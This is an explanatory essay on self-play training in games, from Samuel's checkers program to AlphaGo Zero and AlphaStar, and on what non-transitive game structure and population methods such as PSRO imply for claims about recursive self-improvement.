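# What self-play shows about the limits of recursive self-improvement

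## What are self-play and recursive self-improvement?

Self-play is a way of training an AI system using opponents or problems that come from the system itself or its earlier versions. Programmers have used it since the 1950s, mostly for board games. Its best-known product is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, used no human games, and outplayed every human within days. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems repeatedly improve the means of making better AI systems. Writers on AI often cite AlphaGo Zero as a small-scale example, but whether it is one depends on what improved during its training.

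### One round of self-play in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a board position, it computes probabilities, p, for all possible moves and a value, v, that estimates the current player's chance of winning. The search procedure, Monte-Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has seldom tried. It then computes new move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move.

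Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a round of training that runs like this:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with the search choosing every move. For the first 30 moves of each game the program picks in proportion to π instead of always taking the favourite, and it mixes random noise into the network's suggestions, so that the games differ.
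2. When a game ends, the rules settle who won. The program stores each position along with π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. The training procedure draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the last keeps the parameters small so that the network does not simply memorise its data.
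4. After every 1,000 training steps the new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them it takes over and generates the next games.

Then the cycle repeats. The network improves because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone, so π is a better target than the network's own guess. The network learns to produce without search what previously took 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from those better guesses. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes each pass as a small gain in strength that also raises the quality of the next games. Without the results of finished games, the search would have nothing to correct the network's misjudgements of who is ahead.

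### From checkers to AlphaGo Zero

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an early form of this cycle, run on an IBM 704 computer. Version A of the program adjusted the weights in its scoring formula after each move, while version B kept the same weights throughout the game. If A won, B took over A's weights; if A lost, the procedure altered A at random and tried again. Samuel supplied the board features that might matter, and the program learned how much weight to give each. Good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Eight years later, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay the masters.

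Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, got much further with backgammon, a race game with dice. A single neural network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random parameters. Its early games could last several thousand turns, compared with 50 or 60 for human games. After each move, training shifted the network's forecast of the outcome towards its forecast one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After 200,000 games of self-play, the best network given only the raw board position matched Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. TD-Gammon came close to the level of the best human players only with the addition of the earlier program's hand-designed features. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

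Self-play took longer to succeed in Go. Two self-play programs that preceded AlphaGo, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level, according to Silver and colleagues. The version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 learned first from human expert moves and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor handcrafted features, and after three days of training it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

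Humans still contributed, though. Silver and colleagues list the Go knowledge they built in: the rules, a scoring method, and the board's grid shape and symmetries. They also designed the learning algorithm, the contribution that matters most for any comparison with recursive self-improvement.

### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement is usually traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Recursive self-improvement doesn't require one program to rewrite its own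 code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a version spread across AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware, and defines the process as one in which gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and tried to define what makes a process recursive. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined someone who earns $100,000 a year and uses some of it to buy a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The bond raises the person's income only once, so total earnings after t years go from 100,000·t to 100,500·t, which is still a straight line. If the investor keeps reinvesting the payments, the rate of growth depends on the amount y already accumulated. Then dy/dt = A·y, and the solution, y = e^(At),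 is exponential. Yudkowsky's software equivalent of the single bond is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, run on its own source code. The compiler becomes faster once, and running it again doesn't make it any faster.

Yudkowsky also proposed testing for feedback by changing a process's output and seeing whether the process speeds up or slows down. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been given computers from 2018, chips would have doubled in power every 17 months instead of every 18, so the feedback from chips to chip design was weak. If the engineers had themselves been software running on those chips, six doublings in speed would have made them work 64 times as fast.

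Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate that year, objected that plenty of growth factors encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. He also saw no clear line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. Yudkowsky conceded that a recursive process can stall for ages if its returns are flat or bounded, but he still thought a middle course very unlikely. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes his claim that a process capable of improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for explosive growth, when turned on itself.

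Recursive self-improvement still has no settled definition. AI companies now describe it as close, but according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some count any case in which AI helps make better models, while others count only full autonomy. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) gives a definition between these two: an AI system must take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the changed system for its later work and further improvement.

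### Two loops

AlphaGo Zero arguably meets that last definition. Its games supplied the data that changed its parameters, the changes persisted, and the changed network played the next games. But it ran only a player loop, in which the player gets stronger while the learning method stays fixed, and not a method loop, in which the learning method itself gets better.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a similar distinction in a taxonomy that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and brings diminishing returns, while strong recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also distinguishes lasting improvement of a system from recursive improvement. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the essayist Salvaggio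 (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. For AlphaGo Zero, it is exactly the parameters of one network.

People carried out the method loop at DeepMind. Silver and colleagues measured how much two of their design changes raised the program's Elo, a rating of playing strength on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. Self-play training could not have made either change, because it could alter only the numbers inside the network.

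One borderline case came before the longest training run, when the team automatically retuned the search settings, using a network from the shorter run as the player. A product of training thus helped improve the training method. But the researchers initiated the retuning, and it covered only a few settings, so it looks more like ordinary self-play than recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's test leads to the same conclusion. Putting a much stronger network into the pipeline immediately improves the next games, so the player loop does have feedback. But it doesn't change the loss formula, the network design or the rule for choosing which continuations to explore.

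### The exchange of 2017

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to argue for a fast, local takeoff, in which one project's AI could quickly outgrow everyone else's. On his account of the earlier debate, Hanson expected AI progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on special-purpose parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result, and one laboratory built it with a simple design. Computer Go had also gone from losing to every professional to far beyond human strength in about two years. Yudkowsky did not count this as recursive self-improvement, so it suggested to him that AI could leap ahead even before any recursion began. He granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

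Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not about single games. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero's algorithm among them. Most useful software combines many such tools with a lot of detail, and the detail matters more than the architecture. Finding another good tool is therefore weak evidence about whether a few of them will ever be enough. He thought the complexity of strong, broad systems would be better evidence.

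Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how far generality depends on a few good algorithms. Hanson had the stronger argument on the narrow point, because a program that plays one game cannot show how hard generality is to achieve. But his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks much less plausible. The general language models that followed don't clearly settle the disagreement. Their simple, repetitive architecture fits Yudkowsky's view, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's.

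### What Go provides

Yudkowsky passed quickly over his concession that Go is a closed system, but a lot rests on it. Self-play in Go relies on five features of the game and the training set-up:

- A free and exact simulator. The rules are short enough to program, so a practice game costs only computing time and matches a real game perfectly. The search depends on this as well, since it has to work out what the board will look like after each move.
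- An exact verdict. Every finished game has a winner, and no judge can be fooled. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that when a system trains on its own output, the quality of that self-generated signal limits the gains. Go's signal is nearly perfect, although even here DeepMind had to train with a stricter scoring rule than human players use, because human scoring is ambiguous when a game stops before the borders are settled.
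- An opponent always at one's own level. A beginner who only ever plays champions loses every game and learns little from the results. A copy of oneself is beatable on the first day and still a challenge on the last.
- Progress that adds up. The 55 per cent test compared each new network with the current best and with no earlier one. That is safe only if Go is close to transitive, so that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.
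- Fixed and known rules. Nothing that the network learns on the first day goes out of date, and the program receives the list of legal moves in every position.

Go is convenient in other ways, such as having a board that looks the same from every side, but these seem to matter less. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In both games, pawns move only forwards and a game can end in a draw. AlphaZero beat the champion program in each, without using the 55 per cent test, by always playing with its latest network. Chess and shogi share all five features with Go, so the experiment does not show what happens when one of them is missing.

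A closed domain has fixed rules, an exact simulator that takes little compute to run, and an exact verdict on each outcome. Go is a closed domain and also a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. Silver and colleagues described their method as most directly suited to zero-sum games in which both players see everything.

### Domain-bounded and compounding improvement

Improvement is domain-bounded when the gains stay within the tasks a system trained on and stop at that domain's ceiling. It is compounding when each gain makes the next gains easier or larger, across domains. AlphaZero's gains were domain-bounded. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random parameters, so the chess player did not benefit from what the Go player had learned. The same algorithm worked for each game, but its designers, rather than the system itself,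 applied it to new games.

A working method loop would not guarantee compounding. An agent might keep finding better ways to learn Go without getting better at learning anything else, or the returns might shrink. Yudkowsky described compounding with a number from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor k, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor gives rise to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. For an AI that keeps using its intelligence to become more intelligent, he sketched a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, roughly the pattern of the world economy, and an "explosion" with k well above 1.

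In the fizzle, an amount of work w produces an improvement of only log(w). The system adds that improvement to its capacity for work and tries again, which gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With natural logarithms and a starting value of w = 1,000, the successive improvements are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Even though the system puts all of each improvement into the next round, the second and third improvements are the same to three decimal places.

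## When does beating your past self make you stronger overall?

Plain self-play relies on the same assumption as AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent test, that an agent that beats its latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the assumption that local improvements imply global improvements. This assumption is false in some games, where an agent can beat its predecessor in every round and still end up with the strategy it started with.

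### Splitting a game into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues treat a game as a function φ that takes two agents, v and w, and returns a score for v. An agent is a complete player, such as a neural network with fixed parameters. A positive score means v tends to win. Swapping the agents flips the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). If v wins with probability P, the score could be P − ½ or the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)).

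They call a game transitive if every agent has a rating f and the score is the difference in ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). They call it cyclic if every agent's scores average zero across all opponents, so that wins against some agents come with losses to others. Their decomposition theorem shows that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the proof, each agent's rating is its average score against all agents. The differences between these ratings make up the transitive part, and subtracting them from the original scores leaves the cyclic part.

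Suppose, for example, that A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A ties with C. Counting a tie with oneself, the average scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. If these averages alone determined the results, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1, and A would beat C by 2. Subtracting these margins from the actual results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 2. The three agents still have an order of strength, but the cycle cancels A's 2-point advantage over C, so they tie.

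The split depends on which agents go into the averages. Adding a hundred copies of C to the pool would change everyone's rating, and therefore both parts of the game. This matters for the experiments below because each measures a particular collection of players.

Self-play is well suited to games that fit the Elo model, in which the probability that v beats w is 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))). Here f is an agent's rating and α is a positive constant, so a higher rating improves an agent's chances against every opponent. Training against one fixed opponent works at first but becomes less effective as the agent pulls ahead. On the usual chess scale, a player with an 800-point lead already scores 99 per cent, so further improvement barely changes the results. Self-play avoids this problem because an agent and its copy are always evenly matched.

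Because an Elo rating is a single number, it cannot represent a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier findings of violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess. Elo can also rank players wrongly when there is no cycle, as *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows with a three-player example. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55 per cent of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95 per cent of the time. Player 1 has the edge over both opponents, but if each pair plays 100 games, player 2 wins 140 and player 1 wins 110, so Elo ranks player 2 first. A rising Elo curve, the usual evidence of progress in self-play, therefore shows better average results against a particular pool of opponents, but not necessarily an advantage over each of them.

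### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues' basic example of a cyclic game is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent v scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against agent w. If both points lie on the unit circle, with v at angle a and w at angle b, the score is sin(b − a). The best response to any opponent on the circle, meaning the agent that scores highest against it, is therefore the point 90 degrees clockwise from it, which scores 1.

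The table follows an agent that starts at 0° and repeatedly trains a best response to its latest version. The last column shows a transitive game in which each new agent also beats the previous one by 1.

| Agent's angle | Score against the previous agent | Score against the starting agent | Score against the starting agent in a transitive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | – | 0 | 0 |
| −90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
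| −180° | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −270° | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| −360° | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In the disc game, three straight wins by the full margin lead to the agent at −270°, which loses to the starting agent by the full margin. A fourth round returns training to the starting agent. In the transitive game, the gains add up, and the agent after three rounds beats the starting agent by 3. If the scores are log-odds, a score of 1 is a win rate of 73 per cent, so every new agent in the disc game would pass AlphaGo Zero's test. Anyone watching only those matches would see steady progress.

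Smaller steps make the loop harder to notice. An agent that moves 5 degrees clockwise each round beats its last 35 versions, ties with the one before those, and loses to the 35 before that. Testing it only against a few recent versions would miss the problem.

The disc game has an unbeatable agent, the point at the centre, which ties with everyone. If both players choose it, neither can gain by switching alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Self-play on the circle never gets there, because the best response to any agent on the circle is another agent on the circle. An equal mixture of four versions from the training run, the agents at 0°, −90°, −180° and −270°, would also tie with everyone on average, since their coordinates average to zero, although any one of them can be beaten.

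Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Disc Game Dynamics* that essentially every symmetric zero-sum game (one in which both players have the same options) is a sum of disc games, given the right coordinates for the agents. In each disc, the agents' positions determine whether they form cycles. Agents on a single straight line are perfectly transitive, and their position on the line is their rating. More generally, agents form cycles if they surround the centre, but not if they all lie to one side of it.

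Lechon-Alonso and colleagues tried this on 800 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Simulated evolution decided the winner of each pairing. A single disc game accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in results. Seven of the policies formed a cycle. In that cycle, tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, beats constant defection but loses to a more distrustful imitator.

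The same team proved that if the best direction for an agent to change in does not depend on its opponent, the game must be perfectly transitive. In such a game it hardly matters whom the agent practises against, as long as the results still give it something to learn from, which helps to explain why self-play suits transitive games. In any other game, the choice of opponent partly determines what the agent learns. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that training can stall even in a transitive game, because of local minima or a network that cannot express a better policy.

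### The spinning top

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, so in practice it matters how the mixture changes with skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people play for enjoyment share a common shape. If a game's strategies are stacked by strength, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in loops, the stack resembles a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to nearly everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again towards the top, where results depend mostly on skill.

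If this is right, self-play is most likely to cycle through strategies without getting stronger overall at middling skill, and a program that starts above that level avoids much of the problem. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that built-in search and training on human games both raise a program's starting level. This may partly explain why plain self-play was enough for AlphaGo Zero, which knew no strategy at the start but searched before every move.

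To measure the shape, they introduced Nash clustering:

1. List the strategies and work out the score of each against each.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium, which is usually a mixture of several strategies. The strategies that it uses with positive probability form the top cluster.
3. Remove them and repeat with the rest until no strategies remain.

A cluster's place in the order measures strength, and its size measures non-transitivity. Rock-paper-scissors gives one cluster of three. Adding a fourth move that loses to the other three would create a second cluster containing only that move. In a purely transitive game where no two strategies are equally strong, every cluster has one member. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that each cluster, taken as a whole, does at least as well as any cluster below it, although a particular strategy may lose to one from a lower cluster. When a game has several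 equilibria, they always chose the most evenly spread one, which is unique.

### The enormous cycles in Go

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. The proof constructs strategies that use the board to exchange messages:

1. Each strategy has its own identity number. It opens the game by placing stones only on its own half of the board, in an order that encodes the number. Each half has 180 points, and the possible orders can carry over 1,000 bits of information.
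2. Each strategy reads its opponent's number from the opponent's stones.
3. All the strategies contain the same table, which lists the winner for every pair of numbers. The strategy that the table marks as the loser resigns.

Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain one giant loop. The same argument works for any game in which the players can exchange enough information before the result is settled. In tic-tac-toe they can exchange about 5.6 bits, which is enough to produce any pattern of results among 47 strategies. In ten minutes of a modern video game such as StarCraft, they can exchange at least 36,000 bits.

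The proof shows that Go as a whole is not transitive. It is much weaker evidence about training, because it relies on strategies that resign in response to a coded message, which no player trying to win would do. Czarnecki and colleagues describe these strategies as very weak and place them in the thick middle of the spinning top. They tested separately, by experiment, whether the strategies that training produces form cycles.

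### Nine games and Colonel Blotto

Eight of the nine test games were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For each, the researchers created about 1,000 agents from standard search programs. They varied strength by changing how many moves ahead a program looked, from zero to nine, or how many continuations it simulated, from 10 to 1,000. They varied behaviour by running each setting with 50 random seeds. To cover the lowest levels of skill, they included programs that searched for ways to lose. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

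All nine games showed the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength and small ones near the top and bottom. But the strongest cluster did not always shrink to a single strategy. In 3 × 3 Go it contained more than one, so no single agent was best against all the others. The number of strategies at the top also affects how many different opponents an agent needs in training.

In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, the clusters kept growing with strength. In the version that Czarnecki and colleagues used, each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and wins every field where they have placed more. The score is fields won minus fields lost. The clusters grew because the fields are interchangeable. If 4-3-2-1-0 is a good division, so is every reordering of it, and some reorderings beat others. Shifting each number one field to the right gives 0-4-3-2-1, which beats the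 original on four of the five fields. Another shift gives 1-0-4-3-2, which beats 0-4-3-2-1 by the same margin, and the fifth shift returns to 4-3-2-1-0. A strong player has to mix all the reorderings unpredictably, so better play requires more variety.

Blotto is also a cleaner test than the board games in one respect, because it has only 1,001 possible divisions and the researchers could study the whole game instead of a sample. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, looked similar to Blotto.

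Czarnecki and colleagues explain the difference by purpose, since people designed Blotto and Kuhn poker to study game theory, while games for enjoyment have to reward practice. They add that real games almost always unfold in sequence. Hidden information could be just as important, because a Blotto player commits without seeing the opponent's division and a poker player cannot see the opponent's card. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise say that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or have imperfect information, and they give full poker and StarCraft as examples. The spinning top seems to be a reasonable description of games such as Go and chess, but people also play poker for enjoyment, so a game's popularity is a poor guide to whether it has that shape.

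### Human chess

Search programs may play differently from people of the same strength. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore looked for the spinning top in human games, using over one billion records from two online chess servers. They measured non-transitivity by Nash clustering and by counting loops of three. In every year from 2013 to 2020, both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and were lower above and below that range.

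They also noted that chess players often complain of being stuck in this range. They think players there face many counter-strategies and have to learn to answer them all, so they recommend studying a wider variety of openings. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Most players are in this range, and the reports of being stuck come from online forum threads.

A bigger problem is that a "strategy" in this study is a band of ratings rather than a way of playing. The score between two bands averages the results of many people with different styles, and this averaging could hide real cycles between styles. Neighbouring bands score close to even against each other, so chance could also create false cycles. Where two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the result that Elo predicts. Elo predictions contain no cycles, so this may make the sparsely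 populated ends of the scale look more transitive than they are.

Bertrand and colleagues avoided rating bands by comparing individual players. They used 4.7 million games from the Lichess server, each between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200. They fitted a single disc game to the results and found the players fully transitive when they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft tournament results looked less transitive than chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result supports the idea of a narrow top, at least among the small group of strong players who meet that often.

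### What a sample of agents can hide

Three agents that beat one another in a loop are enough to prove that cycles exist, but a sample without such a loop can't rule them out. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that anyone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock was simply worse. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so a sample of 1,000 agents covers almost none of them.

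The way the researchers built the sample also affects its shape. On a 3 × 3 board, a program that looks nine moves ahead can often see to the end of the game, so changing the random seed changes its play less. This probably explains some of the narrowing at the top. No program can search full-sized Go to the end, so the shape there could be different. For StarCraft, Czarnecki and colleagues warn that they measured the shape of AlphaStar's training run, not necessarily that of the game. The weakest agents lost to nearly all the others partly because later agents had trained to beat them.

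In one check that did not use sampling, they calculated how long a cycle their message-passing proof could guarantee among tic-tac-toe programs that look a given number of moves ahead. The guaranteed length fell quickly as the programs looked further ahead, but it is only a minimum, and longer cycles could exist.

Similar agents can also make a cyclic game look transitive. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, proved this for games in which small changes to an agent change its results smoothly. Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve looks like a straight line, and agents along a line have a clear order. When the spread of a population halves, the cyclic part's share of the variation in results falls to about a quarter of its previous value. In the disc game, with agents at 0°, −5° and −10°, each 5-degree step scores 0.087 and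 the 10-degree difference scores 0.174, as ratings would predict. But cycles can survive however similar the agents are if the population is centred on an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, such as the middle of the disc.

Successive versions in self-play are usually similar, so an orderly ranking among them is weak evidence that the game is transitive. Such a ranking can miss a lot in full-sized Go. Cebra and Strang mention agents that defeat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs, whom those programs would beat easily. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a human Go expert copied a trick from one of these agents and beat programs that top professionals normally cannot. The developer of KataGo, one of those programs, then trained it against such attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker still won 56 per cent of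 its games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo used about 65,000 simulations per move.

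## How much does a diverse population help?

Retraining KataGo against known attacks did not protect it from new ones. A broader approach is to train against a population, a stored set of different agents, so that a new agent loses points whenever it can no longer beat an old one. This prevents many of the loops that plain self-play gets stuck in, if the stored agents differ in ways that affect who wins.

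### Policy-space response oracles

Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed the standard method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in 2017. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing moves. An oracle is any procedure that finds a best response, usually reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the result of the game as the reward. One round of PSRO has four steps:

1. Play every stored agent against every other and enter the average scores in a table.
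2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of that table, treating each agent as a single move. This gives a mixture, with a probability for each agent.
3. Train a new agent to score as well as possible against opponents drawn from the mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. PSRO, also starting with rock, first adds paper, the best response to rock. The equilibrium between rock and paper is all paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. Once the population holds all three, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time and no strategy averages above zero against it, so PSRO stops cycling and returns the mixture instead of a single agent. In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the strongest agent, so PSRO becomes ordinary self-play.

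Researchers usually judge the mixture by its exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent would win against it. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

### Differences that change results

PSRO stops improving once some mixture of its agents ties with every opponent. In the disc game this happens as soon as the agents surround the centre, even if they lie close to it and beat one another only narrowly. Agents further out would be more useful against a flawed opponent. For example, if someone always plays rock, a version of paper that wins 90 per cent of the time is more useful than one that wins 55 per cent.

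Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed a variant called the rectified Nash response, in which each agent with a positive probability in the equilibrium trains only against the agents in the mixture that it beats or ties with. Rock, for example, trains against scissors and gets better at beating it. Training each agent against the opponents that beat it makes the population less varied, because rock becomes more like scissors when it trains against paper, and paper becomes more like rock when it trains against scissors.

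The rectified version maximises what Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity:

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

Here pᵢ is agent i's probability in the equilibrium, φ(i, j) is its score against agent j, and the sum covers all pairs. If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, there are three winning match-ups, each with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3, so d is 1/3. If a win scores only 0.1, d falls to 1/30. If one agent beats all the others, d is zero. A second copy of scissors would share the first copy's probability and leave d unchanged. An agent that plays in a new way but loses would get no probability. Differences in parameters or style affect d only if they change the results.

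Balduzzi and colleagues tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, with 10 coins and three fields, and on differentiable Lotto, in which players position servers on a map to attract nine customers. Both games have many cycles. With equal training budgets, the rectified version did better than standard PSRO and a version that trains against all stored agents equally, while plain self-play did worst.

The comparison put self-play at a disadvantage, because it contributed only its final agent and a good Blotto player has to mix strategies. When the researchers kept all of self-play's past agents as a population, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly outperformed both unrectified versions of PSRO. So in Blotto, standard PSRO's advantage came from storing agents, not from how it chose training opponents.

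If every agent has a trick that works against only one opponent, rectified training fills the population with narrow specialists.

### The critical size

Czarnecki and colleagues measured how many agents a population needs, reusing their samples of agents from nine real games. They started with a population of the k weakest agents in the sample. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the current population on average. If several agents qualified, they picked the weakest, which made the test harder.

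Small populations cycled among strategies in all of these games. Larger ones reached stronger strategies before they began to cycle. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all the games. In the disc game, which is purely cyclic, training kept cycling at every population size. In a purely transitive game, a population of one was enough.

A theorem about Nash clusters in the same paper helps to explain the threshold. If the population contains every member of one cluster, any new agent that beats the whole population must come from a higher cluster. The argument is short:

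1. The members of a cluster form an equilibrium among all the strategies that remain after the removal of the higher clusters. Some mixture of them therefore beats or ties with everything in their own cluster and below.
2. An agent that beats every member also beats every mixture of them.
3. Such an agent therefore cannot come from that cluster or from a lower one.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, dynamite, that beat the other three. Training against rock alone might produce paper, which is no progress, but training against rock, paper and scissors together could only produce dynamite.

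The theorem does not guarantee that such an agent exists or that training will find it. The experiment avoided the second problem by picking from ready-made agents. There is also no simple way to work out the critical size beforehand. Czarnecki and colleagues note that this would require searching the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game. If a game narrows towards the top, as in their spinning-top picture, the number of agents needed should fall as play improves.

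### AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind used a population on a much larger scale to train AlphaStar. StarCraft II has three races, or factions, with different units, and its strategies counter one another in many ways. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a "league" with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents are the ones meant to become strong. They play about half their games against past members of the league and roughly a third against current main agents. Most of the rest are against exploiters and old opponents that they have forgotten how to beat.
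- Main exploiters play only against main agents. They look for weaknesses, which the main agents then have to fix.
- League exploiters play against all past members and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

The training system periodically resets both kinds of exploiter to a network trained on human games, so that they keep trying new approaches. It also matches agents more often with opponents they find hard to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, it meets that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive setting. With p = 1, an agent meets an opponent it beats half the time five times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time.

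The league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors, and stored almost 900 players. The final agents placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, to see what each part contributed. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. With the same two additions, a measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent.

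Another comparison shows that Elo ratings can fail to reflect forgetting. Main agents trained by plain self-play reached an Elo of 1519, almost the same as the 1540 of agents that also played past opponents. But their win rate against the past version that was hardest for them to beat averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the other agents.

Cycles persisted in the league, but almost all of them involved exploiters. Among the agents for one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors loops that involved at least one exploiter and only about 200 that involved only main agents. The exploiters kept cycling through specialised strategies, while the main agents learned to counter them.

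Much of the variety came from people, however. All the agents started from a network trained on 971,000 human games, and training penalized them for straying too far from it. Main agents also earned rewards for following build orders sampled from human players. In the smaller experiments, training without human data reached a rating of only 149. Discovering strategies independently is very hard in StarCraft, since an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft. The league improved on human strategies, but these experiments give little reason to think it would have found them without human data.

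### The cost of more agents

Every new agent has to play the stored ones before PSRO can compute the next mixture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that these games take up most of the running time. With 1,000 games for each combination of strategies, their formula gives 19,000 games to add a tenth strategy for each player in a two-player game, and 3.4 million in a four-player game. Training one best response takes only about 10,000 games.

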